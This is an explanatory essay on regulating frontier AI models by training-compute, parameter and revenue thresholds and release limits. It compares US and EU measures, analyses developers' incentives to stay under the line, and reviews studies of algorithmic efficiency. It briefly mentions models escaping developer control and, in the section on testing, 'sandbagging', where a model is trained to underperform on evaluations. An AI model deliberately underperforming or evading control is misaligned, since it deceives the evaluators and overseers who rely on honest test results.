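# Regulating frontier AI models by size or release frequency: arbitrary lines, loopholes and the liability alternative

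## What size thresholds and release limits are

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time, such as the newest systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Since 2023, governments in the United States and the European Union have written rules for these models alone. The rules mainly address catastrophic risks. California's statute, for example, deals with the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property, because a model escaped its developer's control, carried out a cyberattack without human supervision, or helped someone make a biological weapon.

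A rule of this kind has to separate frontier models from ordinary ones, and most lawmakers have done this with a threshold, a number above which a legal duty or prohibition applies. The number is a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what matters. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that size is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. So it is an open question whether a threshold picks out the dangerous models, and whether a developer can stay below it without giving up capability.

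### Parameters, tokens and training compute

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its parameters, or weights, are the adjustable values inside it, and the simplest measure of its size is the number of parameters, N. Before training, developers split a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model predicts each token from the ones before it, and software adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. D is the number of tokens the model processes during training.

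Training compute, C, is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* compares compute to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. A figure like 10^26 FLOP (a one followed by 26 zeros) is the total for a training run. FLOP is often confused with FLOPS, which measures speed in operations per second.

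For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, engineers estimate the total as:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. Working out the correction takes roughly four more, because the software has to trace the error back both to the parameters and to the intermediate results passed between the model's layers. The formula ignores some smaller terms.

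For a dense model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than three times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the usual American threshold of 10^26. The developer would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold with the same model.

A model's parameter count can be a poor guide to its training compute. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 60 trillion tokens takes the same 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP as the dense model above, at a quarter of the size. Many current models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the network, and only the parameters active on that token count as N in the estimate. A model with 1 trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active at a time, needs 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP for 15 trillion tokens.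 It has two and a half times the parameters of the dense model above and uses an eighth of the compute.

### Triggers, caps and release limits

A trigger is a threshold that imposes duties, such as testing, publishing a safety plan or reporting accidents. Developers may cross it if they fulfill those duties. The compute thresholds in the American and European measures below are all triggers.

A cap is a threshold that nobody may cross. The example most often discussed is a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. Under its draft international agreement, states would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of the American one. Training the 400-billion-parameter model in the worked case would take 36 times as much compute as the cap allows.

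A release limit restricts how often a developer may release a new model, or sets how long it must wait between models or uses of them. So far, a cap on yearly releases is only an idea under debate. California, New York and Illinois require paperwork for each release but don't limit the number of releases. The main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, appears to take the same approach. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the duties in the sponsors' summary, which include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, but no release quota.

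Waiting periods before release have got a little further than limits on how often companies can release models, but only as a voluntary measure. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, invites companies to give the government 30 days to examine a new system before releasing it to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part.

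Any release limit would also need to define a new release. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) includes a similar definition for its reporting duties. It defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as publishing its weights or adding a feature, that makes a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Vagueness in that definition is tolerable when the consequence is another report, but it would matter much more if the definition determined whether a company could release its product this year.

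Regulatory arbitrage means arranging an activity to fall under a lighter rule without changing its substance. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* reports a concern that California's law creates a "regulatory cliff", where companies might stop just short of 10^26 FLOP or organise themselves to stay under its revenue threshold. Outcome-based liability makes a developer pay for harm its model causes, whatever the model's size or release date.

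### How lawmakers moved from parameters to compute

The best-known legal text that uses a parameter count is Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Section 3(k) defines a "dual-use foundation model" partly as one that "contains at least tens of billions of parameters" (Federal Register, 2023). The model must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

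"Tens of billions" of parameters is too loose a threshold to enforce, and the order did not use parameter count to decide who had to report to the government. Section 4.2(b) required the Secretary of Commerce to write the technical conditions for reporting. Until those were written, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it learned primarily from biological sequence data. The section also set a threshold of 10^20 operations per second for large computing clusters. A cluster running at that theoretical maximum would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days.

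The EU AI Act of 2024 has the same split between parameters and compute. Recital 98, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, treats models with "at least a billion of parameters", trained on a large amount of data, as displaying significant generality. This bears on whether a model is general-purpose, not on whether it is dangerous. Parameters also appear in Annex XIII, which lists the criteria the European Commission must consider when deciding whether to designate a model as posing "systemic risk". In the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, "the number of parameters of the model" comes first, ahead of data and compute. But the threshold that applies automatically, without a Commission decision, is 10^25 FLOP. The test for generality has also moved towards compute. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison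 of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the Act's basic duties on documentation and copyright at 10^23 FLOP.

Most real rules therefore use compute, and neither of these texts imposes a duty based on parameter count alone. *Legal Considerations* gives the usual reasons, which are that compute tracks performance more closely than other technical inputs, is hard to manipulate, and can be estimated before training begins. The arithmetic above also supports using compute, since N alone doesn't account for how long the model trained. *Legal Considerations* still finds some use for parameters as a backup measure.

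Once compute was settled as the main measure, lawmakers argued about what to add to it. The version of California's SB 1047, the first big state bill, that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered models above 10^26 FLOP *or* models that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well as a 10^26 FLOP model of 2024. The second test was meant to catch efficient models that reached the same ability with less compute. In the final version, the legislature replaced it with a cost test, so the bill covered models that used more than 10^26 FLOP *and* cost more than $100 million to train.

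Replacing "or" with "and" reversed the effect that falling computing costs would have on the bill's coverage. A model could later pass 10^26 FLOP and still escape regulation because its training run cost too little. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) cites a projection by the Center for a New American Security that the price of a 10^26 run would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones it covered, or more so.

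New York's legislators began with the same pair of thresholds, 10^26 FLOP and $100 million. The New York State Senate text of that version also covered models made by "knowledge distillation" from a frontier model, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually larger one. The amendments of March 2026 removed both provisions, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. The distillation clause was meant to cover small but capable models directly. CSIS doubts it would have worked for long, since developers could find ways to make small, powerful models that the clause did not name.

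New York instead adopted the formula of SB 53, the law California passed in 2025 after the veto. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, contains the 10^26 compute threshold for models and a second threshold of $500 million in annual revenue for companies. Any developer above the compute threshold must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model and notify the state of serious safety incidents. Only a "large frontier developer", above both thresholds, must also write and follow a public safety framework and report its assessments of catastrophic risk.

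The revenue threshold is a negotiated judgement about which companies can afford to comply. Legislators raised it from $100 million to $500 million in response to opponents (Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). The statute's findings state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that further legislation may then be necessary.

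The drafters closed the most obvious ways around both thresholds. A developer cannot stay under 10^26 by splitting training into stages, because later fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) count towards the total. It also cannot stay under $500 million by booking revenue in a sister company, because affiliates' revenue is included. New York and Illinois copied both provisions.

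### The thresholds compared

Three states now have frontier AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's took effect in January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, published by the State Senate, takes effect a year later, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same size thresholds as the other two laws and takes effect in stages, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

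The FRONTIER Act is still a bill. In August 2026, one House member was pressing for a committee session on it in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). House committees cleared 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

| Measure | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost or revenue | Status | Source |
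|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US, 2023) | Over 10^26; over 10^23 if mainly biological sequence data | None | Revoked 20 January 2025 | Federal Register; Congressional Research Service |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Over 10^25, as a presumption of systemic risk | None | In force | Maldonado |
| SB 1047 (California, final version) | Over 10^26; fine-tuned versions of covered models from 3 × 10^25 | Training cost over $100 million; fine-tuning cost over $10 million | Vetoed September 2024 | *Legal Considerations*; CSIS |
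| SB 53 (California) | Over 10^26 | Annual revenue over $500 million for the fuller duties | In force since 1 January 2026 | AGORA; Davis Wright Tremaine |
| RAISE Act (New York, as amended) | Over 10^26 | Same as California | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | New York State Senate; IRMI |
| Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Illinois) | Over 10^26 | Same as California | Signed 6 July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027, many duties from 2028 | Illinois General Assembly; Greenberg Traurig |
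| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (US) | Over 10^26 | Over 36 months. "Large": revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion. "Very large": over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Introduced July 2026; no House floor vote as of mid-September | U.S. House of Representatives; Saxena |

The 10^26 entries in the column match mostly because they take the figure from the 2023 executive order, not because experts agree on it. No model on the market had reached that figure at the time of the order, and Maldonado sees no strong technical basis for it. CSIS cites estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, which listed three models above 10^26 FLOP and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26 as of May 2026. Maldonado cites Epoch's projections that roughly 30 notable models will exceed the American 10^26 threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

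The legal effect of crossing a threshold also varies by jurisdiction. In the EU, passing 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption, which a developer can try to rebut by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. The American state thresholds allow neither rebuttal nor designation, so a model counts as a frontier model if, and only if, it exceeds 10^26 FLOP.

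Under the FRONTIER Act's company tests, a developer counts as large only if it meets both the revenue figure and the spending figure. A laboratory that spent $5 billion on training over three years but had almost no revenue would not count as large.

Some bills base their thresholds partly or wholly on spending. Michigan's H.B. 4668, as CSIS describes it, has no FLOP figure. Its thresholds are over $5 million in compute for the model in question and over $100 million across the developer's models in the previous 12 months. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly defines a frontier model by 10^26 operations or $100 million in compute cost. That definition determines which developers can claim a shield from liability, so crossing the threshold would be an advantage.

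All these figures will become outdated, and the measures differ in who may change them. The European Commission can amend the EU threshold without a new act of the legislature. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but the legislature decides whether to adopt them. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would let a Commerce Department official raise its thresholds by regulation, but only Congress could lower them. The official would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, even though these let developers reach a given capability with less compute and so would normally be a reason to lower a threshold.

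The White House has meanwhile dropped size as a criterion. Executive Order 14409 directs agencies to identify "covered frontier models" through a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, with no published compute figure. The benchmark comes closer to measuring what the government fears, but it lacks the main convenience of a compute threshold, which lets developers work out in advance, with one multiplication, whether a model will be covered.

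## The theory: why a fixed line changes behaviour

Suppose two laboratories train models on similar data with the same methods, one using 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP and the other 1.01 × 10^26. Training the second model took 2% more compute, and no test of ability would reliably distinguish the two. Under California's law, only the second developer has the reporting duties for frontier models.

Any threshold would separate similar cases in this way, so the unfairness of a near miss can't be the whole objection. The more serious objection is that the 10^26 FLOP threshold counts arithmetic operations rather than measuring risk, and no known danger begins at that number. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of American aviation rules, which allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying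 on and landing safely. Someone had to choose one in a billion over two in a billion, but the rule does at least limit the chance of a disaster.

Heim and Koessler (2024) defend such lines in *Training Compute Thresholds*, but concede much of this. Compute correlates with a model's loss (its prediction error), loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect and the imperfections compound. If, for illustration, each of the three correlations were 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to risk, the two would correlate at only about 0.5 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well institutions can cope with an attack.

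### The jump in cost

Even a line set in exactly the right place, on a quantity that tracked risk perfectly, could change what developers build, because crossing it brings the whole cost of the duty at once. Economists call such a jump a notch. *Buenas notches* (Slemrod, 2013), a survey of notches in tax law, gives the basic prediction that people crowd just below the line and leave a gap just above it.

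Suppose the duties cost $20 million for any model above 10^26 FLOP, and each tenfold rise in compute adds $100 million to a model's value, net of training costs, up to the size its developer planned. A developer that planned 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP would gain only 100 × log10(1.2), or about $8 million, by going past the line, so it does better to stop at 10^26. A developer that planned 3 × 10^26 would gain about $48 million, so it pays the $20 million and carries on.

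Write T for the threshold, K for the cost of the duty and V for the value of a tenfold rise in compute. A developer gains by stopping at the line if its planned size falls between T and

T × 10^(K/V)

In the example, K/V is 0.2 and 10^0.2 is about 1.6, so any developer planning a model between 10^26 and about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP does better by stopping at the 10^26 line.

| Cost of crossing the line | Planned sizes at which stopping pays |
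|---|---|
| $1 million | 10^26 to 1.02 × 10^26 |
| $5 million | 10^26 to 1.12 × 10^26 |
| $20 million | 10^26 to 1.6 × 10^26 |
| $50 million | 10^26 to 3.2 × 10^26 |
| $100 million | 10^26 to 10^27 |
| No lawful way to cross (a cap) | Everything above 10^26 |

The dollar figures are invented, but one can still reason about the ratio K/V. A transparency report costs little compared with a training run of this size, and a tenfold rise in compute is probably worth far more than $100 million to the leading laboratories. If it were worth $1 billion, a duty costing $20 million would tempt only developers planning to exceed the line by less than 5% to stay below it. So the theory gives little reason to expect the biggest companies to shrink their models to escape a reporting law. Developers a step behind are more likely to do so, because extra compute earns them less and a compliance team is a new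 expense.

Leading developers may also skip the range entirely. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, which would cross a 1.6-fold range in four months. This is only partly reassuring, because Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju (2026) find that a jump in payroll tax can act as a barrier to growth and distort behaviour far beyond the threshold.

Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, apply the same logic to income tax. They find the upper edge of the range by looking for the taxpayer who is indifferent between stopping at the line and earning more beyond it. But they also find that many people don't respond. In Pakistani tax records, most wage earners just above a line stayed there even though earning slightly less would have left them with more money. Inattention and the difficulty of changing jobs or hours can explain this, but those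 explanations apply less to AI developers, who plan the compute for a large run carefully before they pay for it.

The table understates how quickly losses grow as the cost of the duty, K, rises. A developer that stops at the line gives up between almost nothing and K. If planned sizes are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, doubling K doubles both the width of the affected range and the average loss within it, so the total loss quadruples. For the same reason, several small steps cause less loss than a single large one. Four duties of $5 million each, starting at well-separated sizes, would cause a quarter of the loss caused by one duty of $20 million.

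A cap does not let developers pay K and exceed the line. A developer that planned 10^28 FLOP would lose $200 million of value if 10^26 were a cap, against $20 million if it were a trigger. Nobody would spend more than $20 million on a way around the trigger, however large their plans. A way around the cap is worth more to developers with larger plans, so the companies that would readily pay K under a trigger have the strongest reason to look for a way around a cap. Whether they would also break the cap openly depends on the penalty and the chance of detection.

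### Getting under the line without giving anything up

A developer that responds honestly to the line builds a smaller model, which is slightly safer than the one it replaces if compute tracks risk at all. A developer that gets below the line and keeps the capability is a bigger concern for regulators. Firms often redesign products in this way to avoid tax, and *A characteristics approach to optimal taxation* (Gillitzer, Kleven and Slemrod, 2017) builds a theory around the practice. In one of its examples, American arrow makers responded to a tax on shafts of 18 inches or more by making them 17.9 inches long.

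In the worked example, suppose that better engineering recovers half the value a developer loses by stopping at 10^26. The loss for each tenfold reduction falls from $100 million to $50 million, and the top of the range rises from 1.6 × 10^26 to 2.5 × 10^26. The line therefore affects larger planned models when developers lose less by staying below it.

Heim and Koessler think compute is hard to get around, because a developer that cuts compute will generally end up with a weaker model. But their argument assumes that the architecture and training algorithm stay fixed, and a developer under regulatory pressure could change both. They also recommend counting only pre-training, the main training run, because later fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute and developers repeat it constantly. Yet by their own figures, enhancements after pre-training can improve a model as much as a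 5- to 20-fold increase in compute would.

That leaves a lot of capability uncounted. Slemrod cites the economist Yoram Barzel's observation that a tax statute can't cover every attribute of a product, so buyers and sellers shift towards the untaxed ones. California's drafters, who included fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total, have the stronger argument.

Release limits are notches in time, like the end of a tax year. In Slemrod's ranking of responses to tax, people most readily change their timing, then their accounting, and lastly real activity such as work and saving. Nobody has fully explained the ranking. If it carries over to AI, a yearly release limit would be easier to game than a compute threshold, because a company can move a launch date more easily than it can redesign a training run.

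Exempting small companies creates another way to avoid the rules. Kaplow (2019), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, points out that exempt firms may cause a disproportionate share of harm, partly because the exemption draws harmful activity towards them. California's revenue threshold has this weakness in principle, because the state's rule on affiliates doesn't stop an independent start-up with little revenue from taking on a risky project under the lighter duties.

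### Goodhart's law, gaming and decay

Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart proposed in 1975 when writing about monetary policy, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. Without a compute threshold, developers choose how much compute to use mainly according to the capability they want, so the amount gives outsiders a rough idea of what a model can do. Once a threshold exists, some developers choose the amount to stay under it. A model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP may then come from a developer that wanted nothing bigger, or from one that wanted to use 50% more compute and sought the missing capability by other means.

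Compute can therefore predict capability well for models far from the threshold but poorly for those just below it, where the regulator most needs the prediction. This gives regulators a reason to monitor models just below the threshold. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, mentions proposals to monitor compute use below the threshold to catch developers that split up a training run or outsource part of it.

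A proxy can also fail when nobody is trying to evade it. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute, and they would do so without any law because compute is expensive. *The role of compute thresholds* cites an estimate that improvements in language-model algorithms have the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in about two and a half years. Heim and Koessler call this natural progress, as opposed to circumvention. Gillitzer and colleagues make a similar distinction for taxed goods between repackaging what producers can already make and inventing something they couldn't make before.

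Gaming and decay should produce different patterns. Gaming would produce a cluster of models just under the line and a gap above it, and should increase with the cost of complying. Decay would lower the compute needed for a given capability at every size, including sizes that no law mentions. In practice the two will be hard to separate, because a threshold gives companies more reason to do efficiency research they were already doing, and outsiders can rarely tell why a laboratory adopted a technique.

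Gaming and decay also need different remedies. Tighter drafting, such as counting every stage of training, works against gaming, but decay requires someone to change the number. Whether to raise or lower it is open to dispute. Keeping the line at a constant level of capability means lowering it as algorithms improve, but a lower line catches more universities and start-ups. Heim and Koessler add that society may get better at coping with a given capability, so the line could stay where it is or even rise.

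### The case for a fixed line

Age limits and speed limits are arbitrary at the margin. A person is barely more fit to vote at 18 than a day earlier, and driving at 71 miles an hour is barely more dangerous than driving at 70. Lawmakers set these limits anyway because the alternative is to assess each voter's maturity and each driver's care.

The law professor Louis Kaplow has given the standard economic account of the choice between rules and standards. As Kaplow (2012) defines the terms in *General Characteristics of Rules*, lawmakers set the content of a rule when they issue it, while a court sets the content of a standard, such as a duty to take reasonable care, when it later judges what somebody did. According to Kaplow (1992), in *Rules versus Standards*, rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret and apply. People are also more likely to follow the law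 if they can find out cheaply what it requires of them. However, a rule may cover harmless cases and miss harmful ones.

With a compute threshold such as 10^26 FLOP, a developer knows whether the law applies before it spends money on training, and a university training a model a thousand times smaller can tell it is exempt without asking a lawyer. A law covering "any model capable of causing a catastrophe" would fit the danger much better, but every developer would have to guess whether it applied, perhaps until after a catastrophe. Slemrod notes that a fixed line also confines disputes to the cases near it, although it raises the stakes in those.

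This defence is weaker for frontier AI than for conduct that happens millions of times, like driving. Lawmakers pay to draft a rule once, whereas a standard costs money each time it is applied, so rules save more when cases are frequent. Training a frontier model is rare, and a competent regulator could individually examine the few that have passed 10^26 FLOP so far. The threshold is useful mainly because it exempts all other developers.

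A numerical threshold settles which developers are covered, but not how precise their duties should be. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad safety principles under close supervision and adding specific rules as knowledge improves, because detailed rules become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking. The paper assumes that frontier developers can handle the uncertainty. That is plausible for a handful of rich companies but much less so for the thousands of smaller developers, which is an argument for combining a sharp line with flexible duties.

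Compute thresholds are only partly comparable to age and speed limits. People can't change their age, as Slemrod observes of a Canadian benefit that rose at 30. Compute is more like reported income, which people can change. Drivers can also choose their speed, but slower cars are safer, so a motorway full of cars at 69 miles an hour is a sign that the limit works. A cluster of models at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP would be good news only if their capability had fallen along with their compute.

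### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that the cruder a proxy for risk is, the lighter and more provisional its consequences should be. Crossing the compute threshold should therefore oblige a developer to notify the government and test the model. The test results, which track risk more closely, should then determine which safeguards the model needs. Some precautions, such as protecting the weights from theft, can apply from the start, provided the developer may drop them if the model proves harmless.

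Regulators have good reasons not to start with tests. Nobody can test a model before training it, and thorough testing is expensive. A test can reveal a dangerous capability but can hardly prove that none exists, and a developer can train a model to underperform (known as sandbagging). Other fields also use size to decide who must assess risks. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess the risks they pose, and the rule makes sense even if danger doesn't begin at exactly that number.

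If the line only selects models for closer examination, the complaint that it treats near-identical models differently is much weaker. A developer just above the line pays for some paperwork and tests but can avoid the remaining obligations if its model is harmless, as in the EU, where developers can rebut the presumption of systemic risk. But a dangerous model below the line never reaches the tests that would expose it unless the regulator can bring it in by some other route, which the European Commission can do and the American states can't. This gap widens every year that the threshold stays the same, because the threshold becomes more outdated.

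The filter also leaves developers a reason to stay below the line, and that reason is strongest for those who most expect their models to fail, because staying below avoids both the first test and anything a bad result would trigger. Suppose testing costs $2 million and a bad result brings $60 million of safeguards. With V still at $100 million, a developer that puts its chance of a bad result at 5% expects to pay $5 million, and will stop at the line only if it planned to exceed it by less than 12%. A developer that puts the chance at 90% expects to pay $56 million, and will stop at the line if it planned anything up to 3.6 × 10^26.

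The filter argument doesn't support a cap, because no later test corrects the cap's errors. Heim and Koessler hold that stricter requirements should generally start at higher thresholds, whereas MIRI's draft agreement would set an outright ban far below the existing triggers. That cap can be justified only if the danger is grave enough to warrant stopping a great many harmless training runs.

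## Measurement studies: how well size tracks capability

### Parameter count

In 2022, researchers at DeepMind built a language model a quarter the size of their previous one, for about the same training compute, and it scored higher. The older model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and had processed 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, gave its successor, Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The estimate C ≈ 6ND puts the two close together:

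Gopher: 6 × (2.8 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP

Chinchilla: 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens per parameter | About 1 | 20 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| Above a line at 100 billion parameters? | Yes | No |

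A law regulating models with more than 100 billion parameters would have covered Gopher but exempted Chinchilla, the stronger model. It would also have covered GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and scored almost 24 points below Chinchilla on MMLU.

The comparison isn't perfectly clean. Chinchilla also used a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and a slightly different mix of data, and the team had only these two runs at full scale. But Chinchilla was a test of a prediction from more than 400 smaller runs, and the prediction held. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted one version of it as

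L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the model's prediction error, E is the part that no model can remove, and the other constants come from the data. Adding parameters shrinks only the middle term. On a fixed budget, each extra parameter also leaves fewer tokens to train on, so beyond some size the error rises again. Earlier research had advised developers to put most of any extra compute into size. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow about equally, which means that the huge parameter counts of 2020 and 2021 were partly a mistake.

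Developers have since had a commercial reason to make models even smaller. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 textbook, stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for minimising training error on a fixed training budget. A company with many users also pays to run the model, and smaller models are cheaper to run. Meta's smallest Llama 3 model has 8 billion parameters, a thirty-fifth of Gopher's, but Epoch AI lists its training compute as 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is more than Gopher's.

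A parameter threshold would also have to specify whether it counts all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model or only those active on each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released with open weights in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token. A threshold of 100 billion would cover it only if all its parameters counted. Its 14.8 trillion training tokens imply about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, less than a tenth of Epoch AI's figure for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with far fewer total parameters. Neither count measures capability quite accurately. The experts that are inactive on a given token still add some capability, as Hoffmann and colleagues note, though research at the time suggested that this benefit shrinks as models grow.

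### Training compute

Compute tracks capability better, at least when the models differ a lot in size. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. Their method assumes nothing about compute, yet capability on this scale rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

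Within families of Meta's Llama models that share a training recipe, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 points on average. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 but scored 0.56 points higher, a gain that would have taken far more compute at the Llama rate. OpenAI put its effort into further training of a smaller model, according to a September 2025 article listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page.

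In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to its compute, release period and developer. Ten times the compute would raise a typical model's score from 50% to about 69%. But compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores across all the models, and 45% among those from major developers.

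The same study breaks down the best models' scores into contributions from compute and from better methods, and attributes 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. Compute's share is so large because the top models' training runs grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period. Defenders of thresholds could easily misuse this figure. It supports the claim that the most capable model at a given time will probably be a large one, but gives much less support to the converse, that a large model will be among the most capable. xAI's Grok 4 had the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that reviewers didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

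### How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

Researchers have two main ways to estimate how quickly better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for a given capability.

The simpler method is to pick a level of capability and track the smallest training run that has reached it. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) does this at many levels. The median result is that the compute needed falls 16-fold per year, while a weighted average gives 60-fold. Small samples make the method erratic. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated to a year, that would be a fall of more than 200 million-fold.

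The alternative is to fit an equation. Ho and colleagues use

capability = k × log(compute) + b

where k measures what extra compute buys and b the quality of the algorithms and data. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, and k averaged 0.168, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The answer depends heavily on k, which they could estimate from only three families of models. The Llama 2 family alone implies a fourfold annual fall and the Llama 3.1 family a twentyfold one.

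Other estimates are lower. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives about 3.5-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the compute needed for pre-training halved every 8.4 months, or fell about 2.7-fold a year. It also cites a 3.2-fold annual fall in the cost of running models at a fixed level of performance, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware.

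Anson Ho, who worked on several of these studies, weighs them in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). His guess is about tenfold a year, though he says it changes from day to day.

| Source | Annual fall in compute for a fixed capability | Range given |
|---|---|---|
| 231-model study, cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 (95%) |
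| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5-fold | 2 to 40 (95%), as Epoch AI reports it |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1 to 50 across model families |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |
| MIRI | 16-fold (median) or 60-fold (weighted average) | 2 to 200 (80%), as Epoch AI reports it |

All of these estimates have serious weaknesses. Developers rarely publish how much compute they use for post-training, so the studies mostly don't count it. Some developers also train models specifically to do well on benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is. Some of the equations assume that every laboratory is equally efficient at any given time. Ho reports a critic's argument that one of the earlier estimates could be up to nine times lower without this assumption.

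The higher figures may be more relevant to a regulator, though, who wants to know how small a model can be and still match one that the law covered a year or two ago. Once one developer has reached that level, smaller developers can copy methods or learn from the outputs of stronger models. Mertens and colleagues find that the smallest training run able to reach a modest MMLU-Pro score shrank 50-fold in about two years among major developers, and almost 8,000-fold when small developers were included.

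Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024) that a training run at a fixed line of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $104 million, including an allowance for failed attempts.

| Annual fall | Compute needed in three years to match a 10^26 model of today | Cost at Clark's 2024 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.3 × 10^25 | $13 million |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 | $3.9 million |
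| 10-fold | 10^23 | $104,000 |
| 50-fold | 8 × 10^20 | $830 |

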